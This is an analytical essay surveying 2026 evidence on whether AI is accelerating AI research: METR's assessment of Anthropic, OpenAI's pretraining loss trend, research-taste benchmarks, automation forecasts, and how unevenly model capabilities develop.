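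Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, many from leading laboratories, to do the same tasks with the same coding agent and budgets. They paid the experts to read up on the field first, and used the best human attempt at each task as the standard. They measure taste by how much computing a researcher needs to reach a given score. A system that reaches that score in 20 hours when the expert needed 40 has a multiplier of 2.

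Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% range from 1.15 to 4.37, and cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts. Since December 2025, the leading models' multiplier has doubled about every three months. Their final scores relative to the experts', ignoring computing, have doubled only about every 14.6 months, with no recent acceleration. So models are rapidly getting quicker at reaching the experts' level, but their lead in final scores is growing much more slowly.

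These results seem to conflict with the shadow evaluation, where agents chose experiments badly. The tasks in *TasteVal* have a numerical score and fast feedback, which always show the system whether an experiment helped, while the shadow agents had to decide for themselves what a convincing result would be. The best *TasteVal* result also comes from a newer model than Opus 4.8, so model progress may explain some of the difference. Giving Opus 5.5 the two questions from the shadow evaluation would help separate these explanations.

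A test in another field suggests that the fixed goal does matter. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared AI systems with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to pick better questions.

Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) found a different pattern in *IdeaTaste*, where models matched the research communities on broad directions but fell far behind on concrete approaches. They gave six models the literature up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of the models' proposals with what researchers published in 2026. However, this method rewards a model for predicting what people will do, so an excellent idea that nobody published in 2026 would count against the model.

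How an evaluator interprets these results can change a forecast by more than a year. Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into the AI Futures Model, assuming that it continues and that it reflects taste in frontier research. The model's probability that better taste alone would set off runaway progress rose from 51% to 88%, and its median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. If the trend holds only for problems with a clear score, the forecast should move much less.

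### Can volume replace taste?

Anthropic argues that a system with poor research judgement could still drive rapid progress, because most advances are incremental. The pace then depends mainly on how many experiments a laboratory can run and how soon it gets the results. A laboratory with tireless agents can try every idea that looks plausible without knowing in advance which will work.

Anthropic's own account also contains evidence against this. The company says that working with capable models has produced far more ideas, tools and projects than it can pursue. A laboratory in that position has to choose which ones to work on.

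Suppose a laboratory has enough computing for 100 runs, each testing one idea. A good chooser's ideas work 1 time in 10 and a poor chooser's work 1 time in 50, so on average the good chooser finds ten ideas that work and the poor one finds two. The difference hardly matters if the laboratory needs only one success, because the poor chooser still has an 87% chance (1 − 0.98^100) of finding at least one. But most AI development needs many small gains that add up, and the poor chooser needs an average of 500 runs to find ten. The extra 400 runs cost $40,000 at $100 each, or $400 million at $1 million each.

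Even this assumes every run gives the right answer. A run might instead pass 80% of the ideas that work and, by chance, 5% of those that don't.

| | 1 in 10, 100 runs | 1 in 50, 100 runs | 1 in 50, 500 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working ideas tested | 10 | 2 | 10 |
| Working ideas that pass | 8 | 1.6 | 8 |
| Useless ideas that pass | 4.5 | 4.9 | 24.5 |
| Share of passes that are real | 64% | 25% | 25% |

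With 500 runs, the poor chooser finds as many real improvements as the good one, but three quarters of the ideas that pass are worthless. More runs can fix this too, as long as the errors are random. Retesting the 32 or so ideas that passed would leave about six that work and one that doesn't, and would add less than a tenth to the computing used.

Repeating an experiment doesn't help when the same error happens every time. If test answers have leaked into the training data, a useless idea will keep passing. Repetition also doesn't help if the experiment is too weak to detect a good idea. If each run passed only 20% of the ideas that work, 500 runs would find two of them, no more than a good chooser would find in 100 runs of the same weak test. The shadow agents made the mistake of relying on weak tests when they dropped promising hypotheses after trying them on small, artificial datasets.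 They needed better experiments, and running more of the same kind would have wasted money.

The example also treats the runs as independent, but researchers use each result to choose the next experiment. Jaffe and Sherburn point out that a larger cluster allows more experiments per round but not more rounds. A laboratory with a poor chooser may therefore still fall behind even if it buys five times as many chips.

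Testing ideas in a large number of runs also requires a score to rank them. In *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, frmsaul (2026) makes this point about safety research, where people still have to decide which numbers are worth raising even if AI does all the work of raising them. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) expect quick gains on measurable goals such as efficiency but doubt that these will add up to broad self-improvement.

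Anthropic's argument still holds despite this objection if people keep choosing the goals, because a few good decisions about direction could then guide an enormous number of automated experiments. The argument is much weaker for a laboratory without people. The dispute depends on how much progress comes from raising scores that a laboratory already tracks, which Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know. An AI company could estimate this from its records by working out how much of its latest model's improvement came from work on measures its teams were already using a year earlier.

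## Check whether AI research is already speeding up

A model can pass every test an evaluator sets without speeding up its developer's research, because the work it takes over may never have been what slowed the research down. So an evaluator also has to compare how quickly the developer's models improve now with how quickly they improved before AI did much of the research, and check what else changed. The companies keep most of the necessary records private, but in autumn 2026 Anthropic let an outside group read some of them.

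### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use.

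The published measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. The table shows how fast that score has grown since October 2025, as a multiple of its earlier growth rate.

| Version of the estimate | Growth relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range across other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 |
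| With models from all developers included | 1.4 |

METR offers two explanations for the drop to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year before. The report doesn't mention that the index behind this figure covers tasks with clear answers, or that METR says the index's link to broader ability is uncertain. If coding improved twice as fast as before and research taste hardly improved, the index could still show a doubling. An evaluator therefore can't tell from the figure whether AI systems are improving faster across all their capabilities or only in their strongest ones.

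The estimate also relies on models that Anthropic had not released. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview with no change in the pace of progress. That reading is hard to defend once the unreleased models are included. A LessWrong user replotted METR's graph in *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) and found that a jump at Mythos fits well if the slope afterwards is also 1.63 times as steep, which would still mean that progress has sped up.

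METR guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Readers can't check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were very uncertain how to combine it. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computers between capabilities and safety, though METR had not yet reached a conclusion about that division.

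Bot Mutiny reports that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely by itself, although researchers described "signs of life". So the measured speed-up came from people working with AI.

### A threshold at two

Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold for AI-accelerated progress. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the threshold is met if the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and if the cause is plausibly AI's work on research rather than growth in computing power or other inputs.

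In August, Anthropic said in the public version of a risk report that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Anthropic was less certain in the private version, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Its central estimate there was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

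Nobody can measure research speed precisely enough to tell 1.97 from 2. METR's later interval for benchmark progress, 1.5 to 2.8, is more than forty times as wide as that difference. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its early-warning threshold.

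In the first days of November, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. After reading METR's assessment, Cotra judged that the company had already crossed the threshold. In an amended securities filing of 10 November, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, and expressly not on what it had observed from current models. Under the policy, an expectation is enough. The announcement is therefore a forecast by people with inside knowledge, and it adds no new measurement to METR's.

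### OpenAI's pretraining loss

In November, OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same held-out sample of the company's own code. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, before any reinforcement learning. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast.

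The loss is a logarithm. If it is a natural logarithm, as is usual, the probability that a model gave to the correct next token rose by about 2% a year on average during the slow period. At the recent pace, it would rise by about 17% a year.

The sevenfold ratio depends heavily on how slow the earlier period was. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar pretraining scores, although the models are nearly three years apart. OpenAI's progress in those years came mostly from later stages of training. *gw's Shortform* (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and benefited all at once from two years of ordinary human research, with plenty of computers available to use it. If so, the sudden fall can be explained without AI having sped up the research.

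This explains the timing well, and it predicts that the rate will drop once OpenAI has used up the backlog, whereas AI-driven progress should continue. Nine months of data isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. The philosopher Toby Ord also worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement, and OpenAI admits that the held-out sample is small.

Even if pretraining has really accelerated, AI systems may not be improving seven times as fast. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that GPT-4o and OpenAI's reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's loss curve and stressed that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning.

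Broader capability indices show no matching break for OpenAI. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR researchers hypothesized on 5 December that models differ in how well they use additional output, such as longer reasoning. If so, a model could be much better at prediction without gaining as much from thinking for longer.

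### How much of the speed-up comes from AI?

A laboratory's pace can rise because it hires more people, buys more computers, finds a better training method or gets more help from AI. To separate these causes, an evaluator has to check whether the growth rate of each input changed. If research staff grew 2.4-fold a year both before and after October 2025, that growth was already part of the old pace and can't explain a faster one. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration at Anthropic.

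A better training method is harder to rule out. In a late-2026 entry in the thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a LessWrong user points out that the pace of OpenAI's progress on the capabilities index also roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025. Perhaps Anthropic got the same benefit from large-scale reinforcement learning a year later.

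METR partly agrees, since it thinks factors other than AI probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025. It credits AI mainly with the pace since then. But OpenAI's faster trend also lasted after 2024, when AI agents were too weak to do much research. A sustained fast pace is therefore weak evidence that AI helped, and the case for the 80% depends on the evidence that Anthropic redacted.

#### What a doubling implies about researchers

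If AI has doubled overall progress, it must have sped up researchers more than twofold. Cotra supposes that half of past progress came from larger training runs and half from better software. If training runs keep growing at the old rate, software progress has to triple to double the total, because 1 + 1 has to become 1 + 3.

Researchers also need computers to test their ideas. Tadepalli, whose model of coverage and efficiency also measures research capacity, borrows a formula for this from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026):

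software progress ∝ L^0.55 × C^0.45

L is research labour, human or AI, and C is the computing power available for experiments. If C grows only at its old rate, tripling software progress takes about 7.4 times as much labour (3^(1/0.55)). If the company increases C in proportion to labour, tripling both is enough.

Cotra estimates a labour speed-up of about 4 to 9 times, giving labour and experiments equal weight and allowing for some uncertainty in the size of the acceleration. Cotra raises the present figure to perhaps 10 because several months of faster research have used up easy ideas. Anthropic staff say informally that internal models make them about 12 times as productive, but this gives Cotra's estimate only limited support. METR had earlier criticised Anthropic's use of a staff survey in its February risk report, partly because people find it hard to give calibrated answers to such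 questions.

#### Who gets the credit for the extra computers?

Tadepalli argues that Anthropic had good reason to expand its computing for experiments. If AI lets each researcher test far more ideas, it makes sense to give them more computers to run the tests. One employee told METR that the team was no longer held up by code and was now "only bottlenecked on ideas & compute", according to Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026). METR's statement about training compute doesn't cover computers used for experiments.

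If labour and experiment computing grew by the same factor, the formula attributes 55% of the credit to labour and 45% to computing. AI would then account for 44 of METR's 80 percentage points, and the additional computers for 36. This assumes that each additional chip costs Anthropic the same. If the price rose steeply as Anthropic bought more chips, it would have bought fewer, and AI's share would be larger.

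Someone asking what AI has done for Anthropic can fairly use the 80% figure, which includes gains from additional computers, because the company would have had less reason to buy them without AI. But a software intelligence explosion has to work with hardware held fixed, so the 44% figure, which excludes those gains, is the better guide to whether one could happen.

### Why a faster pace may not sustain itself

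Suppose AI tools double a laboratory's pace and then stop improving. The laboratory now uses up the easy ideas twice as fast, so later discoveries need more work. Cotra points out that hiring and growth in computing used to offset this rising difficulty at the old pace. Unless computing grows faster, the help from AI has to keep increasing to hold the new pace, and it has to increase faster still for research to accelerate further.

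An evaluator should look at whether successive gains of the same size on the benchmark index take less and less time. At 1.9 times the old rate, a gain that used to take twelve months takes a little over six. In a self-sustaining loop, the next gain might take four months and the one after that less than three, with no additional chips or staff. If each still takes six months, AI has sped up research once, and further acceleration has to come from something else.

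METR's published estimate compares the average rate before October 2025 with the average rate afterwards, so it can show that the pace changed but not whether it is still rising. After OpenAI's trend changed in 2024, the new trend stayed roughly straight, which shows that one doubling of the pace need not lead to another. Anthropic's computing power also keeps growing, so researchers would have to separate its effect from any second doubling, as with the first, before attributing that doubling to AI speeding up AI research.

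Lorica reports that METR looked for bottlenecks and found none that would obviously prevent further acceleration over the next year. This matters more than another benchmark result would, because the interviews and internal forecasts cover work that benchmarks miss. It also fits Tadepalli's account, since a company that can keep buying computers will not run short of them for experiments. But Anthropic also redacted details of the bottlenecks.

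### The case that the loop is too weak

The technologist Ramez Naam accepts that AI already helps to improve itself. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, published in September 2026, he estimates that this feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. His main reason is that progress keeps getting harder, so keeping up the pace takes exponentially more resources. AI may have to get better just to keep progress from slowing.

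In a simple model, a loop sustains itself when each gain leads to another of equal size. At a fifth of that strength, a gain of 1 leads to a further 0.2, then 0.04, and the total never exceeds 1.25. At a tenth, the limit is about 1.11. With a loop this weak, AI would add something to every human advance, but progress would still depend on the people and computers that started it.

Naam also argued that AI progress showed no signs of accelerating. METR's assessment appeared less than six weeks later and is strong evidence against that claim, at least for well-specified tasks at one company. It also surprised people who follow the subject closely. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times during 2026.

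The assessment is much weaker evidence against Naam's estimate of the loop's strength. A company can double its pace with AI's help and still have a loop that fades, because the size of the current speed-up doesn't show how much faster the next generation of AI will make research. Naam's estimate should probably rise, since it used data from before the assessment, but nobody outside Anthropic can say by how much. Naam says that the estimate could be wrong and that better data are needed. Anthropic has withheld the data that would improve the estimate most.

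### Lossy self-improvement

AI researcher Nathan Lambert relies less on numbers in Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*. He expects models to become central to AI development, but he expects friction to keep progress closer to linear than exponential.

Part of the friction arises because agents are good at improving a single number, such as a model's loss, while the best researchers make many ideas work together without damaging the model's other abilities. Lambert estimates that over 90% of the difficulty of post-training is in the last 1 to 3% of performance. Later evidence mostly supports this. GPT-5.6 Sol did post-train a smaller model from a short prompt, but largely by adapting existing settings, and METR found no fully autonomous contributions of high significance to the most important parts of training.

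Lambert also expects diminishing returns from more agents. A researcher can use three or four agents well, and a few people can direct 30 or 40, but hardly anyone could think of 300 useful tasks a day. Copies of similar models also tend to propose similar solutions. The Anthropic employee who was short of ideas and computing described a similar limit. Yet the company's measured pace roughly doubled, so these limits don't rule out a large speed-up. They would matter more at the next doubling if agents write even more code and the supply of good ideas stays the same.

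Finally, Lambert doubts that companies will let AI systems control billions of dollars of computing for complete training experiments, and expects people to keep competing for those resources and deciding which projects get them. Nothing in METR's public findings contradicts this, but it is a prediction about managers' choices, which competition could change.

Lambert expected 2026 to "feel like a huge step" without a takeoff. That forecast roughly implies a single change to a steeper straight line, so METR's assessment is much weaker evidence against it than against Naam's claim that there was no acceleration. Lambert would find it much harder to explain the line steepening again within a year or so without a matching increase in computing.

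### When might full automation arrive?

In February 2026, Thomas Kwa of METR published an eight-parameter model that predicted 99% automation of AI research and development in about 2032, according to METR's *Notes*. The model is a simplified version of the AI Futures Model. The prediction predates METR's assessment of Anthropic, and entering a faster current pace into such a model would normally produce an earlier date.

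Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, estimates at least a 60% chance that AI research without human involvement will happen by the end of 2028. In *Import AI 455*, he defines this as having a system that could plausibly build its own successor autonomously. He bases the forecast on public evidence, mainly that AI scores for coding, reproducing papers and speeding up training are rising rapidly. He also cites PostTrainBench, where AI systems try to improve small language models. In spring 2026 the best systems scored 25 to 28%, compared with 51% for versions trained by human experts.

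The tests Clark relies on mostly have clear scores, so they are better evidence that AI can automate engineering than that it can choose research goals. Clark says it is unclear how much of research, as opposed to engineering, AI can automate. The forecast therefore rests on the assumptions that ordinary engineering drives most progress and that a fairly uncreative system could still advance the field, though more slowly. Clark also expects a proof of concept with a smaller model before it happens with a frontier model, which costs far more to train.

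OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, a target it could meet with people still supervising the system. The date is based on OpenAI's plans and on its having announced its "research intern" on schedule. Lorica reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also thinks a burst of advances in training algorithms could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing to them.

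Two more recent extrapolations give earlier dates. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI forecasts, extended Anthropic's internal figures on how much of its research Claude leads. Mowshowitz quotes his result, which is that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and could plausibly be near full automation by the end of that year. But Anthropic's figures cover only work that people supervised, and Claude did the grading. The remaining tasks may also be harder than the ones Claude took over first, so extrapolating from the early ones could easily give too early a date.

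Cotra's extrapolation gives the shortest timeline. If the acceleration compounds, with each gain in AI bringing a proportionate gain in research speed, a naive projection reaches superintelligence within a year of November 2026. The projection starts from METR's estimate of a doubled pace, but the compounding is an assumption, and the public data contain only one change of pace to test it against.

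## Judge whether abilities that nobody trains for will stay weak

None of these forecasts requires AI to be good at anything except AI research. The first system to drive RSI could be broadly capable anyway, if training a model for research also improved everything else it does. The AI researcher Daniel Paleka expects only some of the improvement to spread. Paleka's *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* (2025) gives the fullest argument that such a system would be uneven. It comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

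1. Abilities rise mainly where developers apply optimisation pressure.
2. Developers apply that pressure to AI research before anything else.
3. Gains in AI research carry over only partly to other tasks.
4. So the first system to drive RSI will be strong at AI research and uneven elsewhere.

"Uneven elsewhere" could mean that the system is worse at other tasks than at research, or that it is worse at them than people are. A system that is superhuman at research and merely excellent at law would be uneven only in the first sense.

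### Three phases of AI development

Paleka argues that AI progress is much more obvious in coding than in other work because the AI industry is small and can't have many priorities. In his view, every company serious about winning the race is trying to automate one job, AI research. Until the resulting acceleration runs into diminishing returns, the companies have little reason to automate other jobs, except to earn money or attract investors and staff.

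He divides the history of AI into three phases. At first, developers trained each system on data for one task or coded it by hand. From 2019 to 2023, they trained ever larger models on broad internet text, and abilities of all kinds improved without anyone targeting each one. Since then, developers have again chosen which abilities to improve, using carefully sourced data and reinforcement learning environments.

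The middle phase is a large exception to the first premise. Paleka thinks something similar may happen again once reinforcement learning has grown enough to improve performance on tasks that developers never trained on. But he expects a smaller effect than pretraining had, because the abilities still missing are more specialised and less related to one another.

Paleka expects that for a year or two, public models will do much worse outside AI research than they could with some attention, because the best staff will be working on AI research. He doesn't claim that the neglected abilities are especially hard. After that period, a teacher or a novelist would see automation arrive more abruptly than AI researchers did.

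The premise about priorities is the weakest, because developers also have a strong reason to train abilities that earn money. Epoch AI notes that they are investing heavily in training environments for particular industries. Microsoft AI (2026) describes a "hill-climbing machine", a combination of data pipelines, training environments, rewards and tests that improves a model on whatever domain the company specifies. A company with such a machine can use it for accounting as well as for AI research. So the abilities developers have no reason to train are those that neither speed up research nor earn money, and there are far fewer of these than there are abilities outside AI research.

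### Neglected abilities and stubborn ones

Andrej Karpathy, who let an agent tune his own training code, has given two reasons why models come out uneven. One is that reinforcement learning favours verifiable tasks. In a review of 2025, quoted by Willison (2025), he called training on automatically checked rewards the major new stage in building a language model. In a 2026 talk, Karpathy complained that Claude Opus 4.7 could restructure a codebase of 100,000 lines and yet told him to walk to the car wash, according to Dubach, in *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*. (The car has to get there too.)

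His other reason is that the mix of training data is partly an accident. GPT-4 played chess far better than GPT-3.5. According to Karpathy, as cussid-huaz records in *Jagged Intelligence*, much of the improvement came from someone at OpenAI adding a large amount of chess data, although it had looked like a benefit of scale. This is a reason not to treat every improvement as general progress, but it's an anecdote, and it doesn't show how much better GPT-4 would have played without the extra data.

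Some popular examples of uneven capability are weaker evidence than they look. Karpathy has contrasted ChatGPT's voice mode, which fumbled very simple questions, with OpenAI's best coding agent, which could work on a codebase for an hour. Voice mode was running on an older model from the GPT-4o era, as Willison points out, so the comparison mostly shows that OpenAI had neglected a product.

Karpathy's review of 2025 also reports that models trained on mathematics and code puzzles learned to break problems into steps and go back over their work. Those habits should help with many problems that the training didn't include.

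Helen Toner, who led the workshop report on automating AI research, makes a different case. Toner, in *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, looks for features of a task that could hold AI back even when a developer wants the ability:

- Nobody can check the result soon, as with business strategy.
- The model can't get at the background knowledge. Toner describes a colleague who manages research grants through several awkward university websites, with guidance that is partly out of date, and has to know whom to call for an exception.
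- Other people are trying to make the system fail, as in military work or anything open to hackers.
- The work is physical, or goes better with hands-on experience.

AI research does well on all four counts. Much of the work can be checked, models can read the codebase as text, colleagues want the system to succeed, and the work is done on computers. A developer that divided its effort equally between AI research and grant administration would probably still automate AI research first. This supports Paleka's conclusion without relying on the premise about priorities.

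It also distinguishes abilities that are weak because nobody has trained for them from those that resist training. Spending more money can improve the first kind fairly quickly, but it doesn't make it quick to find out whether a ten-year business strategy was right. Toner says that AI could stay jagged and still eventually beat people at most or all tasks, and is more interested in the order in which abilities arrive and the time between them.

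### Why benchmark scores rise together

The argument depends mainly on the premise about carry-over. If training on one ability raised all the others equally, developers could focus training entirely on research and still get a broadly capable system.

Benchmark scores seem to show that models good at one kind of task tend to be good at others. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies principal component analysis to the results behind Epoch's capabilities index. This method finds the weighted sum of scores that explains as much of the variation between models as possible. That sum explains about half of the variation, and every benchmark that matters has a positive weight in it. In a separate comparison, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks of the same kind and 0.68 between benchmarks of different kinds. Models' coding ranks therefore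 predict their mathematics ranks fairly well.

Epoch AI points out that two different worlds would produce this pattern. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on everything, so raising it makes a model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, each ability takes separate work, and developers do all of it because customers want models that can do many things.

Suppose a company works separately on ten unrelated skills and improves each a little with every release. All ten scores rise over time, so they correlate almost perfectly, even though improving one skill did nothing for the others. Epoch AI warns that its own correlations are inflated in this way because it compares models from a wide range of dates.

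The component after the common factor in Epoch AI's analysis is more informative. It is highest in models that are good at operating computers and bad at vision and very hard mathematics. The five highest-scoring models are all Claude models and the five lowest are all from OpenAI, hence the name "Claudiness". Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and its models had not also become exceptional at advanced mathematics. Epoch AI treats this as only slight evidence for the contingent world because the component is borderline significant.

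That weakness at mathematics didn't last. By late 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge had used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis. But nobody outside Anthropic can say how much of the improvement came from training on coding and how much from training on mathematics.

Comparing models of about the same age removes most of the effect of release dates. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) did this using four tests of knowledge, mathematics and coding. A single factor explained 92% of the variation among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, and 64% among models released from September 2024, when reasoning models arrived. This timing closely matches Paleka's phases, in which general ability dominated while developers scaled up pretraining, then fragmented as they trained for particular skills.

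The 64% comes from only four models. Random scores for four models on four tests would often produce a figure about that high, and Krakauer says so small a sample can't confirm a second factor. Earlier studies disagreed on the number of factors. Zhou writes in *ADELE technical blog* that one found a single general factor and another found three.

Comparing a new model with its predecessor can show more directly that gains in one ability only partly carry over to others. OODA Loop's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis benchmarks* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored much higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on an index of coding agents but about the same on a broader index of intelligence, though it used fewer tokens. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2026) found that on long office tasks, the new model's analysis improved but the presentation of its work got worse. That decline would not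 be expected if one underlying ability determined performance on every task.

Epoch AI suggests a better test, which is to find an unusual task that nobody trained for and check whether scores on it rise with general capability. This is difficult because outsiders don't know what a model was trained on.

### A weakness that lasted about six months

ARC-AGI-3 looked like a good candidate when it came out in March 2026. It consists of turn-based puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them. ARC Prize, which created the games, tested about 500 members of the public to find out how many actions a typical person needs.

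Much of GPT-5.6 Sol's weakness on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark came from the test set-up. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) reports that the company was puzzled by the model's low score. The model had solved long-standing open problems in mathematics and finished a Pokémon game, but it did badly at these simple-looking puzzles, as we would expect if neglected abilities stay weak. The same model's score tripled when OpenAI let it keep its earlier reasoning between moves and condense long histories.

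ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* now reports results both from the standard set-up and with a provider's adapter. In the standard set-up, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. With the adapter, it also keeps its hidden reasoning. The later scores in the table come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

| Model | Standard set-up | With provider's adapter |
|---|---|---|
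| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | not reported |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

With the adapter, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep needing fewer actions than AI even after AI could finish the games.

A prominent lagging ability therefore rose above the human level within about six months. It's much less clear whether the improvement carried over from training on other tasks. The competition's organisers think that these games and the recent mathematical proofs both draw on finding goals, planning, memory and exploration. If they're right, training for mathematics and long coding projects would have improved performance on the games.

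But by late 2026 the skill was no longer neglected. ARC Prize had offered large prizes, and Faisal reports that 8,466 teams entered its two competitions. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes an entry that scored 75.56 on the public ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard with an open model on a single graphics chip. The agent kept files of confirmed rules and rejected guesses and didn't train on the test games, which sounds like carry-over from ordinary coding skill. But Frieder's work was optimisation pressure too, even if it came from outside the big companies. One of the submissions switched partway through to weights that Frieder had improved by reinforcement learning, and Frieder credits the results to many separate choices in design and training.

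Learning from long experience may be a better current example of a weak ability. In July 2026, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) introduced a test in which models repeatedly play a complex board game, and reported little evidence that they improved with practice. This weakness would also matter in research, where a system has to learn on the job. However, the result is older than GPT-6 Astra, and ARC-AGI-3 is a reason not to assume that a weakness found in July still exists in December.

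### Chat models that control robots

Robot control is closer to a real test of carry-over, because a company that wants a better AI researcher has no reason to train it. In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) gave general chat models control of simulated and real robots. Anthropic's composite score rose from 0.115 for Claude Opus 4 to 0.389 for Claude Mythos Preview. Claude's speed-ups on the training-code test also grew a great deal between these two models.

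Some of these tasks may not have been new to the models. Balancing a pendulum, for example, is a classic exercise that appears all over the internet. The researchers therefore invented a game based on pinball, in which the model moves a set of flippers to keep a ball in the air. All the models did badly when they had to choose each movement themselves. The newer Claude models did much better than the older ones when they could write a program to do it, because they learned more from their failures and revised the program, though their first attempts were no better.

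This suggests that skill carries over because a model that is very good at code can turn an unfamiliar problem into a programming problem. GPT-6 Astra did something similar in a version of ARC-AGI-3 that let it run code. It wrote a maze solver and a program to predict the movements of patrolling guards. A strong AI researcher should therefore be fairly good at anything it can write a program for, including tasks its developers never thought about.

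It should be much worse where a program is little help or too hard to write. When the models moved a robot arm directly, they completed at most 5.5% of kitchen tasks such as putting a plate on a stove. None got a humanoid robot up from the floor in any trial. They did much better when they could supervise a controller that other people had trained for robots, but on familiar tasks they still did worse than that controller did alone.

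In November 2026 Artificial Analysis tested language models on ten household and industrial tasks using a simulated humanoid of the same type, the Unitree G1. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts, which is impressive for a general model. This result can't be compared directly with the failures in July, because Berman and colleagues found that a model's score depends as much on the robot and its controls as on the model. For example, a model that tells a humanoid where to walk needs much less physical skill than one that has to move every joint.

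Robots that work well with their hands have mostly had direct training. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, a roboticist explains that a person steers the robot through a task hundreds of times, and a model then learns from the recordings. Robots learned to spread peanut butter and insert keys this way. So the robot evidence supports partial carry-over from general progress, which improved an ability that chat models had no special training for, though specialised training improved it further.

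### How the gap can grow while the weak abilities improve

To illustrate partial carry-over with invented numbers, suppose that other abilities gain 3 units for every 10 units of research ability that training adds, and that a competent person has 5 units of those other abilities.

| Research ability | Other abilities | Gap | Compared with the human bar of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 7 | Below |
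| 20 | 6 | 14 | Above |

Between the two rows the gap doubles, but the other abilities also rise from below the human level to above it. The system has become more jagged if jaggedness is measured by the gap, although this no longer matters to someone who only cares whether the other abilities reach the human level.

This is roughly the disagreement between the writer Tomas Pueyo and his critics. *The Shape of Artificial Intelligence*, from The Algorithmic Bridge, describes how Pueyo drew human ability as a fixed circle and AI as a jagged shape that grows until it covers the circle. On this view, AI may stay worse at running a vending machine than at other tasks, but it will eventually run one better than any person. Coey observes in *On Jaggedness* that the gap between AI's best and worst performance keeps growing while its worst remains well below the human level. Coey's view matches the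 first row of the toy example, and Pueyo's matches the second.

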